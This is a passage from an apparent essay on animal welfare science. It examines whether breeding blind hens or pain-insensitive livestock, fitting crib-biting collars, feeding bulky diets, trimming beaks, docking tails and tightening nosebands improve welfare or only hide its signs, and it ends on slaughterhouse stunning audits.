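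In another test, the researchers separated each chick from its pen mates for two minutes with either wire mesh or a solid board. Sighted chicks called more behind the board, where they couldn't see the others. Blind chicks reacted much the same to both barriers and were slower to move overall. Collins and colleagues suggest that the blind chicks either minded isolation less or were so distressed that they froze. The researchers favour the first explanation because the blind chicks seemed barely aware of where their companions were.

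A follow-up study, later published as *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (Hocking, Haldane and colleagues, 2015), added a strain that goes blind after hatching. Sandøe and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that nearly 30 per cent of the chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4 per cent of sighted chicks. Adult hens that had always been blind spent 8.2 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6 per cent for hens that had lost their sight and 21.2 per cent for sighted hens. Sandøe and colleagues conclude from all this that blind hens probably fare worse, so the second premise is false.

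That claim is a little too strong. The argument was about crowded hens that injure one another, but Collins and colleagues studied young chicks in small groups with little pecking. They concede that in some systems social stress may be so high that blindness is "the lesser of two evils". None of these experiments compared the moods of blind and sighted hens in a crowded commercial flock.

The strain may matter too. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026) reports that blindness made no difference to body weight in the strain Ali used. The blind chicks quickly found food and water by walking in circles. Collins and colleagues had counted circling as abnormal behaviour and a possible sign of poor welfare, but a blind chick may circle simply to find food or water. Researchers who have validated an indicator in ordinary animals may need to validate it again in altered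 ones.

A farm that switched to blind hens would also have to change its housing, which makes the switch somewhat less appealing. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) reports that a researcher working with another blind strain had to replace the nipple drinkers with cups, and that the birds adapted better when they had sighted birds to follow.

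### Does the case refute the view that only welfare matters?

Sandøe and colleagues mainly reply that an option can be better than the present one without being the right one. They compare blind hens to enriched cages. Someone might think these cages are the least bad housing available and still oppose them because they delay something better. Sandøe and colleagues make this argument as well as a factual one because some other alteration might really improve welfare.

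Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose sighted hens have a welfare of 3 today, blind hens would have 4, and sighted hens in a much better barn would have 7. If there is a 50 per cent chance that farms will build the better barn, expected welfare without blind hens is 5. Suppose also that breeding blind hens cuts that chance to 10 per cent, because the pecking that made people demand the barn has stopped. Expected welfare is then 4.3. Breeding blind hens raises expected welfare only if the chance of reform stays above one in three. Someone who cares only about welfare can therefore oppose blind hens, provided they have evidence that reform is likely, not merely possible, and that blind hens would make it less likely.

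Sandøe and colleagues accept the alteration if no better option is available and the altered animals truly fare better. They explain the widespread disgust as a sensible everyday reaction, since quick technical fixes to biological problems usually fail and blindness usually makes life harder. But they don't think this reaction is enough to reject the alteration in the rare case where it works.

They also doubt that rival views are better. Webster's appeal to telos draws on the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who wrote that "telos is not sacred" and saw no moral problem in changing an animal's nature if this made it happier. A hen bred to be blind arguably has a different telos from a sighted hen, so keeping her in a way that suits a blind hen doesn't violate it. Webster would need the stronger view that lacking a capacity normal for the species is a loss even if no animal is worse off for it.

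It is also hard to object to the breeding on the grounds of animal rights. Unlike a sighted hen that is blinded, a hen bred blind never had sight to lose, and if the breeder had chosen other parents, a different hen would exist instead. This argument depends on timing, though, because altering an embryo that would otherwise have grown up sighted would deprive that particular hen of sight.

Sandøe and colleagues show that blind hens don't refute the view that only welfare matters, but not that the view is true. Thompson mentions another possible objection, that the wrong lies in the character of people willing to do anything to an animal to protect their profits. This objection could hold even if every hen were content.

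### Removing the unpleasantness of pain

Blindness affects suffering only indirectly, but Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, proposes to remove part of suffering directly. Pain has a sensory side, which includes where it hurts and whether it burns or stabs, and an affective side, which is how much one minds it. People on morphine often report that they still feel pain but mind it less, as do some people with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Shriver argues that the affective side is what makes pain a form of suffering.

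Animal experiments suggest a similar division. If researchers repeatedly stimulate a rat's sore paw in a dark chamber, the rat comes to prefer a light one. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate, or rats given morphine, still pull the paw away but don't develop this preference. Mice engineered to lack the protein P311 reacted normally to heat and pressure, but they didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received a painful injection.

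Shriver argues that farms ought to switch to animals that lack the affective side of pain if four factual claims are true. The claims are that factory farming causes a great deal of unnecessary suffering, that too few people will give up meat to end it, that the altered animals would suffer less on the same farms, and that shoppers would accept their meat. Shriver would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat altogether, but doesn't expect them to.

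One objection is that pain protects animals. Shriver admits that altered livestock might be worse at learning to avoid injury, but replies that they would keep their reflexes and that sows and veal calves in small pens can do little to hurt themselves. Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, answer that most farm animals live in groups and have to cope with fights. Pain also makes an animal rest a damaged joint, which helps the joint heal. A pen safe enough for an animal that can't learn from pain would probably leave it very little to do.

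Shriver also acknowledges that an animal without the affective side of pain might still feel fear, anxiety or depression, depending on how much the alteration covers. If farm workers believed that it couldn't suffer, he adds, they might handle it more roughly, and it could end up worse off than before.

Monsó and Hintze consider a more radical alteration, which leaves an imaginary pig called Wilbur with no unpleasant feelings. They suspect he would miss out on some pleasures too. Good experiences may need bad ones for contrast, and becoming absorbed in a challenge may require the capacity for frustration. Both ideas are speculative, and Monsó and Hintze acknowledge a rival theory that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are independent. They also think bad feelings help animals attain other goods, such as social relationships.

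They agree with Shriver that Wilbur would be better off than pigs are now. But they argue that he would be worse off than an ordinary pig in a good environment, so researchers should spend their money on improving pigs' environments instead. The disagreement is therefore largely about what farms can be persuaded to do.

### Rollin's rule

Shriver accepts Rollin's proposed limit, called the conservation of welfare. Engineered animals "should be no worse off than the parent stock would be" without the engineering, and ideally better off. The rule forbids engineering a faster-growing pig whose legs hurt, but allows a blind hen if she really fares better than a sighted one.

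The rule is less clear when farmers respond to the alteration. Suppose sighted hens have a welfare of 4 in a certain barn and blind hens have 5. The farmer then doubles the flock, which lowers the blind hens' welfare to 3 and would have lowered sighted hens' welfare to 1. The blind hens are better off than sighted hens would be in the crowded barn, but worse off than sighted hens were before the crowding. If the farmer crowded the barn only because the hens were blind, the fair comparison is with sighted hens in the uncrowded barn, and the alteration breaks the rule. Ali found that crowding affected blind hens less, which might tempt a farmer to crowd them.

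Anyone enforcing the rule would also have to measure whether the altered animals are worse off. If the alteration changes the signs of suffering, a farm could appear to comply while its animals suffer as much as ever.

### When the feeling goes and when only the sign goes

Suppose breeders alter two herds of cows so that cows with damaged feet no longer limp. In one herd, a damaged foot no longer feels unpleasant. In the other, it hurts as much as before. An inspector who scores lameness by how cows walk gives both herds full marks. Whether the score has failed as a proxy for welfare depends on which herd is being scored and on what welfare consists of.

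| Welfare as | Feeling gone | Only the limp gone |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | No failure: the foot no longer makes the cow suffer | Failure: she suffers unnoticed |
| Health and functioning | Failure: the foot is still damaged | Failure: the foot is still damaged |
| Natural living | Failure: she lacks a normal protective response | Failure: she lacks a normal protective response |

The score is misleading on every view if the cow no longer limps but still feels pain. If she no longer feels pain either, people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and further measurements of the cow will not settle the disagreement.

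The "no failure" verdict applies only to the feeling the breeders removed. If the untreated foot later keeps the cow from reaching her feed, she will go hungry, and the score won't reflect her hunger. An alteration can also remove pleasures. A hen with no urge to dustbathe isn't frustrated without litter, but she never enjoys a dustbath either. Sandøe and colleagues point out that this is a loss if welfare consists of pleasant feelings, but apparently not if it consists of satisfied preferences.

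Marian Dawkins has proposed a definition that doesn't mention feelings, under which an animal fares well if it is healthy and "has what it wants". The cow whose foot doesn't bother her may have what she wants, but she isn't healthy. In *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, Birch (2022) observes that such definitions make indicators easier to validate but don't capture why welfare matters as well as definitions that mention consciousness. The difference is large for altered animals because researchers can test what a cow will work for much more directly than what she feels.

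### How far evidence can tell them apart

Blind chickens are a real example of the difficulty. In the 2026 study, researchers laid birds on their backs, held them for 15 seconds, and timed how long they stayed still after being released. This stillness is called tonic immobility, and it is the fear response that French breeders used to select quail. Blind birds needed more attempts before they went still (1.58 on average, compared with 1.31), and they generally got up sooner.

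The blind birds may have been less frightened because they couldn't see the person holding them. But the mutation that blinds them also disrupts a signalling molecule that brain cells use, and it may prevent a frightened bird from going rigid. By 70 days, only blind males got up sooner than sighted birds. Blind females stayed still as long as sighted birds did, so the result offers little reassurance about laying hens. More encouragingly, blind birds stayed calm when people carried them, and some cocks even crowed, although this was an informal observation.

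Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by testing sighted birds in hoods. If hooded birds got up as quickly as blind ones, the sight of a person would probably explain the difference. If they stayed still for much longer, the mutation more likely suppresses the response itself.

Mice that lacked P311 still reacted visibly to painful stimuli but did not learn to avoid the places where they received them. Someone who watched only for flinching would have concluded that nothing had changed. The mice may no longer have minded the pain, or they may have become worse at learning about places. The second explanation would be less likely if they could still learn where to find food. Even then, the test works only if avoidance depends on unpleasant feelings. Monsó and Hintze note that insects learn to avoid harm while scientists still debate whether they feel pain, so an altered animal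 might keep avoiding harmful places without minding them.

The best evidence that the feeling has gone comes from people, who can say that morphine or damage to the cingulate makes them mind pain less. When a rat with the same drug or damage also stops avoiding the painful place, the most likely explanation is that it minds less too. That inference is weaker for an engineered gene that nobody has studied in humans, and weaker still for hens, whose brains are organised differently from mammals' brains.

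Researchers could also test for pain by letting the cows that don't limp choose between plain feed and feed containing a painkiller. If those with damaged feet learned to choose the painkiller more often than healthy cows did, they would probably be in pain. A lack of preference would be harder to interpret, since the cows might not have connected the feed with the relief.

All these tests depend on some response that the alteration has left intact. They work best when breeders have removed one sign, such as a limp, and the animal can still learn, choose and make an effort. If an alteration dulls all these responses, the animal may feel nothing or may be suffering with no way to show it, and observers can't tell which from its behaviour.

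Sandøe and colleagues put the burden of argument on those who object to alterations that do improve welfare. However, it is usually unclear whether an alteration improves welfare, and a breeder selling quiet animals has an incentive to treat quietness as a sign of comfort. The breeder should therefore have to provide evidence that the animals no longer suffer.

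## Experiments that stop a behaviour without meeting the need behind it

People can also stop a behaviour directly, with a strap, a drug or a change of feed, without changing the animal's genes or living conditions. This is often the quickest way to lower a stereotypy count. Its effect on the animal depends on whether the behaviour was helping it cope, which researchers have tested in crib-biting horses.

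### Collars for crib-biting horses

A crib-biting horse grips a fence or stable door with its front teeth, pulls back with an arched neck and often gulps air. *Management Considerations for the Cribbing Horse* (Mastellar and Bennet-Wimbush, 2020) reports that about 4.4 per cent of horses in the United States do this, for 15 to 65 per cent of the day. Nobody has reported it in free-ranging feral horses. Owners dislike it because it ruins fences and wears down teeth, and because crib-biters get more colic. The usual remedy is a collar that makes flexing the neck uncomfortable.

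McGreevy and Nicol (1998), in *The effect of short-term prevention on the subsequent rate of crib-biting*, put collars on eight horses for 24 hours, which stopped six of them from crib-biting. On the first day after the collars came off, the horses crib-bit more than they had before and more than control horses did, an effect called post-inhibitory rebound.

A rebound suggests that the urge to crib-bite builds up from within, as hunger does when an animal goes without food. By contrast, a horse that shies at plastic bags doesn't shy more after a day without seeing one, because the urge depends on the bag. McGreevy and Nicol considered and rejected two other explanations, that the cribbing bar had become a novelty and that the horses had become hungrier. They note that behaviour motivated in this way is generally thought to serve a function, so preventing it may harm welfare.

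A later experiment, *Efficacy and effects of various anti‐crib devices on behaviour and physiology* (Albright, Witte and colleagues, 2016), found no rebound. Eight crib-biting horses wore two kinds of collar and a muzzle in random order, each for a week, with a week off in between. All three devices reduced crib-biting, but on the first day without a device the horses crib-bit about as much as they had before wearing it.

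The difference in duration may explain the conflict, if the urge to crib-bite builds up over a day and levels off within a week. Eight horses may also be too few to show a rebound reliably. But the lack of a rebound doesn't mean that the horses had lost interest. If they had, they would have crib-bitten less than normal after the collar came off, and Albright and colleagues found that they went straight back to roughly their normal rate. Mastellar and Bennet-Wimbush also cite an experiment in which horses worked as hard for a chance to crib-bite as for sweet feed. A collar therefore seems to stop the behaviour without reducing the urge to perform it.

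### Why the hormone results conflict

It is harder to tell whether the collar makes a horse feel worse. McBride and Cuddeford (2001), in *The Putative Welfare-Reducing Effects of Preventing Equine Stereotypic Behaviour*, took blood every 20 minutes for 11 hours from four crib-biters and four ordinary horses, on days with and without a crib-strap. The strap cut crib-biting by 96 per cent. Average cortisol rose from 34 to 49 nanograms per millilitre in the crib-biters and by about as much, from 18 to 34, in the ordinary horses. Since the ordinary horses had no crib-biting to prevent, the strap itself was probably stressful.

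That doesn't rule out an extra cost to the crib-biters. They had worn such devices before, so they may have minded the strap less and the loss of crib-biting more. The figures for individual horses show how little the averages can settle:

| Crib-biter | Crib-bites per hour without strap | Crib-bites per hour with strap | Cortisol without strap | Cortisol with strap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 21.4 | 24.7 |
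| Horse 2 | 273.5 | 7.7 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Horse 3 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 | 60.3 |
| Horse 4 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 48.7 | 58.1 |

Horse 3 had by far the largest rise in cortisol. It had come from another stable and never crib-bit on either day. The average rise in the other three was only about 8. Among the ordinary horses, one animal accounted for three quarters of the total rise.

McBride and Cuddeford also measured cortisol around bouts of crib-biting or weaving (swaying the head and neck from side to side). In five horses it averaged 45 when a bout began and had fallen to 29 after forty minutes. They interpret this fall as a sign that stereotypy reduces stress. However, cortisol had been rising before the bout, and a temporary peak comes down anyway. To show that the behaviour brought it down, researchers would need to compare these peaks with similar ones that no bout followed.

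Other experiments found no rise in cortisol when horses couldn't crib-bite. McGreevy and Nicol tested six crib-biters and six ordinary horses in *Physiological and behavioral consequences associated with short-term prevention of crib-biting in horses* (1998). According to McBride and Cuddeford, the experiment removed the surfaces they could bite instead of using a strap, so the horses had no uncomfortable device to react to. The crib-biters had higher cortisol than the other horses throughout, but it didn't rise significantly when they couldn't crib-bite. Albright and colleagues found no rise with collars or a muzzle either. They also had metal rings implanted in the gums of six horses. Cortisol rose only on the day of surgery, though the rings soon stopped working.

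In *The physiological consequences of crib-biting in horses* (2015), researchers injected 22 crib-biters and 21 controls with ACTH, which triggers cortisol release, and measured cortisol in their saliva for three hours. It averaged 4.8 nanograms per millilitre in the controls, 5.6 in crib-biters that crib-bit during the test and 6.4 in crib-biters that didn't. Only the last group differed significantly from the controls. The researchers concluded that crib-biting helps horses cope and that preventing it may be a mistake. *Do stereotypies help or harm?* (Hildebrand and Zaleśny, 2025) describes the last group as horses that were not allowed to crib-bite, but the original abstract says only that they didn't. If they were free to crib-bite, they may have differed from the other horses before the test.

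Hildebrand and Zaleśny count seven studies of horses in which abnormal behaviour generally went with higher cortisol and six in which it went with lower cortisol. The tally doesn't help much because the studies tested different things: whether crib-biters differ from other horses, whether a bout lowers cortisol, and whether a strap raises it. The same horse could be more stressed than others, get some relief from crib-biting and dislike the strap.

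The evidence that a collared horse still wants to crib-bite is stronger than the evidence that the collar distresses it. An owner might reasonably use a collar to protect an old horse's teeth. The case for using one to prevent colic is weaker, since gut trouble may cause crib-biting rather than result from it. McGreevy and Nicol's crib-biters ate more when they couldn't crib-bite, and their foregut movement slowed when they could neither eat nor crib-bite. A horse in a collar should at least have hay available all day.

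These devices can also mislead an inspector without stopping the behaviour. With the strap on, McBride and Cuddeford's horses did nearly 90 per cent of their remaining crib-biting in the half hour after each of their two meals, so a visitor at any other time would have seen almost none. Stables also fit bars to the door so that a weaving horse can't swing its head outside. According to *Causal factors of oral versus locomotor stereotypy in the horse*, horses often carry on weaving inside, where a passer-by is less likely to notice.

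### Bulky diets for hungry chickens and sows

Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that the parent birds (broiler breeders) become obese and ill if they eat as much as they want. Farms therefore ration them. Savory, Hocking and colleagues (1996) report in *Is Broiler Breeder Welfare Improved by Using Qualitative Rather Than Quantitative Food Restriction* that rationed females eat a quarter to a half as much as unrestricted ones and finish the day's food in about ten minutes. They then peck at objects and drink too much. Pregnant sows also get too fat if they can eat as much ordinary feed as they want. They receive less than half of what they would choose to eat, according to *Trough half empty*, and hunger contributes to their bar-biting and empty chewing.

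A farm can instead dilute the feed with fibre such as oat hulls and offer more of it, or add an appetite suppressant. The animals then do less repetitive pecking or chewing. *'Freedom from hunger' and preventing obesity* (2009) describes two interpretations of this change. One is that a bulky meal fills the stomach and takes longer to eat, so the animal is more satisfied and behaves more naturally. The other is that "metabolic hunger" remains however the farm limits growth, because the animal still gets less energy than it is trying to obtain.

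Savory and colleagues tested eight diets on 96 young female breeders, from two to ten weeks of age. They watched the birds in the afternoons and took blood at six and ten weeks. Six of the diets show the problem:

| Diet | Weight gain | Time pecking the cage | Time sitting | Corticosterone (ng/ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ration | 823 g | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.6 |
| 60% oat hulls | 1,132 g | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.4 |
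| 40% sugar-beet pulp | 882 g | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5.2 |
| 5% calcium propionate (an appetite suppressant) | 1,089 g | 0.2% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| 50% sawdust | 433 g | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Unlimited ordinary feed | 2,350 g | 0.1% | 14.0% | 1.3 |

The birds on sawdust gained about half as much weight as the rationed birds, never seemed to rest and had the highest level of the stress hormone corticosterone. Yet they pecked the cage as little as birds with unlimited ordinary feed, so anyone who judged the diets by cage-pecking would have rated these two equally.

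Rationed birds also spent 8.2 per cent of their time pecking at the empty feeder. Birds on the bulky diets never did this because their feeders were never empty, so part of the apparent improvement came from how the comparison was set up.

The results for oat hulls and calcium propionate are less clear. Corticosterone levels in birds given either one didn't differ significantly from those in rationed birds or birds with unlimited feed. The ratio of two kinds of white blood cell, another common sign of stress in birds, was nearly the same in rationed birds (0.34) and birds with unlimited feed (0.32), so it couldn't have been used to detect relief from hunger. Savory and colleagues concluded that less abnormal pecking can't be taken to mean better welfare, and that restlessness may be a better guide to hunger. By that standard, the birds on calcium propionate did best of those on restricted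 growth, though they still sat for less than half as long as birds with unlimited feed.

### Are the animals less hungry?

An obvious way to test hunger is to make an animal work for food. Savory and colleagues cite an experiment in which rationed birds were 3.6 times more motivated to eat than birds that were normally fed freely but had gone 72 hours without food. But seeing and tasting food can itself increase appetite. Hungry birds also peck more anyway, so pecking a key may hardly feel like work to them.

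In *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* (2014), Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues tested 60 birds that had to wade through water to reach a platform of wood shavings, which never held any food. Over eight tests the stretch of water became longer and deeper, until its depth exceeded the length of the birds' legs. Birds on the commercial ration reached the shavings in more tests than birds fed two or three times as much, got there faster and spent longer searching for food. The test therefore detected differences in hunger without giving the birds anything to eat.

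Several of the same researchers then tested bulky diets. *Dilution of broiler breeder diets with oat hulls prolongs feeding* (Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 birds given the standard ration, the same feed with 20 or 40 per cent oat hulls, or unlimited feed. The three restricted groups got about the same energy, and their final weights were within 2.5 per cent of each other. Birds on 40 per cent oat hulls spent longer eating and walked less than birds on the standard ration. But the gene for AGRP, a protein that drives eating, was no less active in their brains. In birds with unlimited feed, it was less than a twelfth as active.

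AGRP expression is the best evidence for metabolic hunger, because it clearly distinguished fed from hungry birds and the oat hulls didn't change it. The water test added little this time, because restricted birds crossed in only 7 to 13 per cent of tests and diet had no significant effect even with the unrestricted birds included. But AGRP doesn't show how the birds felt. A bird whose brain still registers a shortage of energy may be more comfortable with a full stomach and something to do.

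Researchers can also let the birds choose. In *Quantifying hungry broiler breeder dietary preferences using a closed economy T-maze task*, Buckley, Sandilands and colleagues (2011) taught 12 hungry birds to associate coloured arms of a maze with an ordinary ration or a modified diet. The birds showed no preference, but most also failed to choose the ordinary ration when the researchers made it 50% larger, so they had probably not learned the task. Hunger may have been part of the reason. EFSA's *Welfare of broilers on farm* links food restriction to poorer learning and to fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, where the more inert mice also had fewer.

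Arrazola and Torrey (2019), in *Conditioned place avoidance using encapsulated calcium propionate as an appetite suppressant*, had more success with 24 birds on a milder ration. They gave each bird pills of calcium propionate in a compartment of one colour and dummy pills in a compartment of another, with 20 grams of ordinary feed both times. The pills hid the taste, so the birds could learn only from how they felt afterwards. When the birds later chose between the colours, they increasingly avoided the one where they had been given calcium propionate. This suggests that calcium propionate suppresses appetite by making birds feel unwell rather than by satisfying their hunger.

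The researchers paired calcium propionate with the colour each bird had liked best at the start, so some of the shift may have come from that preference fading. But other findings support their interpretation. Arrazola and Torrey cite work in which birds on diets with 6 to 9 per cent calcium propionate developed mouth sores and stomach damage, while birds on ordinary feed had none. A nauseous bird can therefore score as well on a stereotypy count as a satisfied one.

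The evidence from sows is more encouraging. According to *Effect of dietary fibre on the behaviour and health of the restricted fed sow*, adding fibre without changing the energy supply at least doubled eating time, cut stereotypy by 7 to 50 per cent and cut the work sows would do for food by 30 per cent. The review attributes these changes to reduced hunger, as long as the diet still meets the sow's nutritional needs. In *Feeding motivation and stereotypies in pregnant sows fed increasing levels of fibre*, Bergeron, Bolduc and Ramonet (2000) found that sows on a very high-fibre diet showed less stereotypy in the first two hours after a meal but worked no less for food. Unlimited feeding reduced stereotypy further.

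The type of fibre may explain some of the disagreement. *Effects of dietary fibre on behaviour and satiety in pigs* discusses the hypothesis that bulky fibre satisfies a pig only briefly after a meal, while fibre that ferments in the gut keeps it satisfied for many hours. If so, a sow fed bulky fibre could look calm to an inspector at her morning meal but be hungry again by the afternoon.

Fibre therefore probably relieves some hunger in sows. In broiler breeders, it gives the birds more to do, but there is little evidence that it makes them less hungry. Calcium propionate probably makes them feel worse. A scheme that rewarded farms for less pecking would count all of these as the same improvement.

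### Cutting off the part that gets hurt

Trimming hens' beaks and docking pigs' tails work differently. They reduce injuries, which an inspector is more likely to count than the behaviour that causes them. A hen with a blunt beak can still peck, but she does less damage, and a docked pig has less tail for other pigs to bite. Neither procedure gives the animals anything more to forage in or chew. Dimming the lights, another remedy for pecking, doesn't either, but it involves no cutting.

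Both operations can prevent serious injuries. A bitten tail hurts and can become infected, and untrimmed hens can peck some of their flock to death, as happened in Muir's early generations. But every animal undergoes the cut, including those that no other animal would have injured, and the injury count becomes a weaker measure of living conditions. For example, *Impact of feeding a high fiber diet and roughage on stress* (2025) notes that in broiler breeders, hunger or a lack of chances to forage can increase injurious pecking, which damages feathers and skin. In a trimmed flock, the same hunger would leave fewer wounds for an inspector to find.

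How a scheme defines tail injury can change which farm it rewards. Three hypothetical farms each keep 100 pigs. The first has bare floors and undocked pigs, and 30 pigs have bitten tails. The second has the same floors but docks every tail, and only 5 have bites. The third provides straw and leaves tails undocked, and 8 have bites. A scheme that counts bitten tails ranks the second farm best, while one that counts intact tails ranks the third best, because the farms score 70, 0 and 92 respectively.

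Some governments pay farmers for pigs with intact tails, which removes the reward for docking. EU law also bans routine docking and requires farms to try improving conditions before they dock, yet most pig farms still dock tails. Counting intact beaks works less well, because a hen with an untrimmed beak may still peck other hens. An inspector has to check her neighbours' feathers as well.

### Nosebands that hide an open mouth

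Dressage judges mark horses down for opening their mouths or sticking out their tongues, which the judges take as signs of tension or resistance to the bit. A rider can earn a better mark by training the horse to be comfortable with the bit, or by strapping its jaws together with a tight noseband.

In *The Effect of Noseband Tightening on Horses' Behavior, Eye Temperature, and Cardiac Responses* (2016), Fenner, Yoon and colleagues fitted 12 horses with a double bridle, which has two bits, and set the noseband at four levels, from unfastened to no space beneath it. At the tightest setting, the horses' heart rate and eye temperature rose and their heart rate became less variable, all of which suggest stress. They chewed less and stopped licking. Once the bridle came off, they licked, swallowed and yawned more than they had before wearing it.

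This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on crib-straps, because the horses showed signs of stress as well as a rebound. The rebound came after both the bits and the noseband were removed, so the noseband may not explain all of it. But the horses wore the same bits at every noseband setting, so the tight noseband probably caused the changes in heart rate and eye temperature.

The International Equestrian Federation (FEI) tightened its checks in May 2025, when its stewards began using a standard gauge to confirm that there is 1.5 centimetres of space between the noseband and the front of the nose. This equipment rule also makes the judge's measure more reliable, since a horse with some room can show discomfort by opening its mouth. Riders still gain from a closed mouth, so they have a reason to use the tightest setting the gauge allows.

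### Drugs for animals that pace

Zoos sometimes give drugs to animals that pace, and fluoxetine has reduced pacing in several bears. If the drug improved their mood, it helped them, even though their enclosures stayed the same. But a drug that only made them drowsy would reduce pacing just as well.

McBride and Cuddeford gave crib-biting horses naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids, and crib-biting fell by 84 per cent. This fits the idea that crib-biting is rewarding and that the drug removed the reward. But the horses also spent 20 per cent of their time resting, up from 5 per cent, so they may just have been sleepy. A zoo that medicates a bear should therefore record whether it explores, forages and plays more, or only sleeps more. The zoo should also keep trying to improve the enclosure, because visitors and managers have less reason to pay for a better one once the bear stops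 pacing.

### Giving the animal what it seeks

Enrichment can reduce the same behaviours by providing what the animal is missing. Crib-biting is linked to diets high in grain and low in forage, and Mastellar and Bennet-Wimbush recommend more forage, time outdoors and the company of other horses. Outdoor time and company reduce crib-biting but don't eliminate it, while a toy reduces it only slightly. Dividing the grain into many small meals may increase it, because horses crib-bite most around feeding. The remedy has to match the need. Mink paced less when they had a running wheel, but not when they had a ball and chain.

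A horse given hay is still free to crib-bite, unlike one wearing a collar. If it crib-bites less, it has probably found something it prefers or lost some of the urge, so other measures should improve too. Hildebrand and Zaleśny describe an experiment in which horses with abnormal behaviour moved to a high-forage, high-fibre diet. Stereotypy fell by about 70 per cent and cortisol by 30 per cent. In another, leopard cats had lower cortisol once they had enrichment and hiding places than in barren cages.

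But cortisol doesn't always fall. In gorillas, it rose after zoos introduced enrichment, even though the animals explored more and showed less repetitive behaviour. Both excitement and distress can raise cortisol, so the held-out measures should include something besides it, such as how hard the animal will work for what it lacked.

Suppose a stable introduces collars and extra hay at the same time, and crib-biting almost disappears. An assessor can find out which of them was responsible by taking off the collars and leaving the hay:

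| | Only the collars worked | The hay met the need |
|---|---|---|
| Crib-biting with collars and hay | Low | Low |
| Crib-biting after the collars come off | Back to the old rate or above it | Still low |
| Effort to reach a surface to bite | As much as before, or more | Less than before |
| Measures that nobody rewards | No better | Better |

The hay must stay during the test, because removing it would bring back the need. The horses might then crib-bite more than ever, as animals that lose enrichment sometimes do, which would show that the hay mattered to them rather than that it had failed.

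Old crib-biters may fail the test even if the hay has helped, because horses rarely stop crib-biting once they have started. For them, the effort they make to reach a surface and the unrewarded measures are more informative than the count. The test is clearer in young horses, because Mastellar and Bennet-Wimbush report that crib-biting typically begins at around 20 weeks of age and that foals fed grain straight after weaning were four times as likely to develop it.

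## Records from welfare audits and payment schemes

When McDonald's began counting how many cattle its suppliers failed to stun with the first shot, failures became rare and stayed so. These slaughterhouse audits are probably the clearest case of a welfare indicator that remained useful after it became a target. Schemes that reward farms for animals with good feathers, feet or tails, or with few parasites, have had more mixed results.

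### Five scores in the slaughterhouse

Beef plants usually stun cattle with a captive-bolt gun, which drives a metal bolt into the skull so that the animal is unconscious before workers hang it up and bleed it. If the shot fails, the animal is wounded and awake until somebody shoots again. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture hired Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs handling equipment, to survey 24 slaughter plants. In *Objective scoring of animal handling and stunning practices at slaughter plants* (1998), she reported that only 4 of 11 beef plants (3 of 10 in her later papers) stunned at least 95 per cent of their cattle with one shot. At six plants, more than one animal in ten needed another shot, most often because of poor gun maintenance. The plants knew when Grandin was coming, so their stunning may have been worse on ordinary days.

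Grandin turned the survey into a scoring system, which McDonald's and Wendy's adopted in 1999. An auditor watches about 100 animals and answers a yes-or-no question about each one: did it fall, did it bellow, did it need a second shot? Grandin (2012), in *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter*, gives the pass marks for cattle:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Stunned with one shot | At least 95% |
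| Unconscious when hoisted for bleeding | 100% |
| Mooing or bellowing in or entering the stunning box | At most 3% (5% if a device holds the head) |
| Falling anywhere in the plant | At most 1% |
| Moved with an electric prod | At most 25% |

A plant must pass all five. It fails outright if the auditor sees an act of abuse, such as beating an animal or dragging one that can't walk.

Plants that keep failing McDonald's audits lose a very large customer. *Progress and Challenges in Animal Handling and Slaughter in the U.S* (Grandin, 2006) reports that the company bought beef from about 90 per cent of the country's large and medium-sized plants. The industry didn't take the audits seriously until McDonald's dropped one very large plant as a supplier. Grandin saw more improvement after that than in the previous 25 years.

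| | 1996 survey | 1999 audits | 2003 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle stunned with one shot, average | 89.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Cattle stunned with one shot, worst plant | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Cattle vocalising, average | 8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Cattle vocalising, worst plant | 32% | 17% | 6% |

The share of cattle that needed a second shot fell from about 10 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent. In 2010, two restaurant companies scored 30 beef plants for stunning, and all 30 reached the 95 per cent standard. A year later, one of 34 plants fell to 92 per cent.

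It is less certain how much of this the audits caused. The survey covered about ten beef plants, the later figures come from suppliers to restaurant chains, and nobody followed a comparison group of unaudited plants. Grandin (2012), in *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, partly credits government inspectors' stricter enforcement of the humane slaughter law. The average had already reached 96.2 per cent in the first year of audits. Plants may have reacted within months, or started to improve when the industry published Grandin's standard in 1997, or McDonald's suppliers may have been better than average all along. Grandin also designed the audit, trained the auditors and reported the results. In the early years the auditors worked for the companies that made the hamburger patties, which some customers regarded as a conflict of interest.

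McDonald's and Wendy's probably didn't raise their averages simply by dropping their worst suppliers, which would have done nothing for the animals at the dropped plants. They removed only three beef plants early on, and all three returned to the list under new managers. The companies' supplier numbers fell later because of mergers.

Evidence also comes from before-and-after comparisons within single plants. At one plant, 8 per cent of cattle vocalised before workers put a lamp over a dark entrance, and none did afterwards. Most changes were of this kind and cost little. A non-slip floor for a stunning box cost between $200 and $3,000, and only two of the 74 plants audited by 2003 had to buy major equipment.

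### Why the stunning score was hard to fake

A missed shot, unlike pacing, itself causes suffering. To reduce missed shots, a plant has to service its guns, keep the cartridges dry and stop the cattle from slipping, and each of these makes their deaths less painful.

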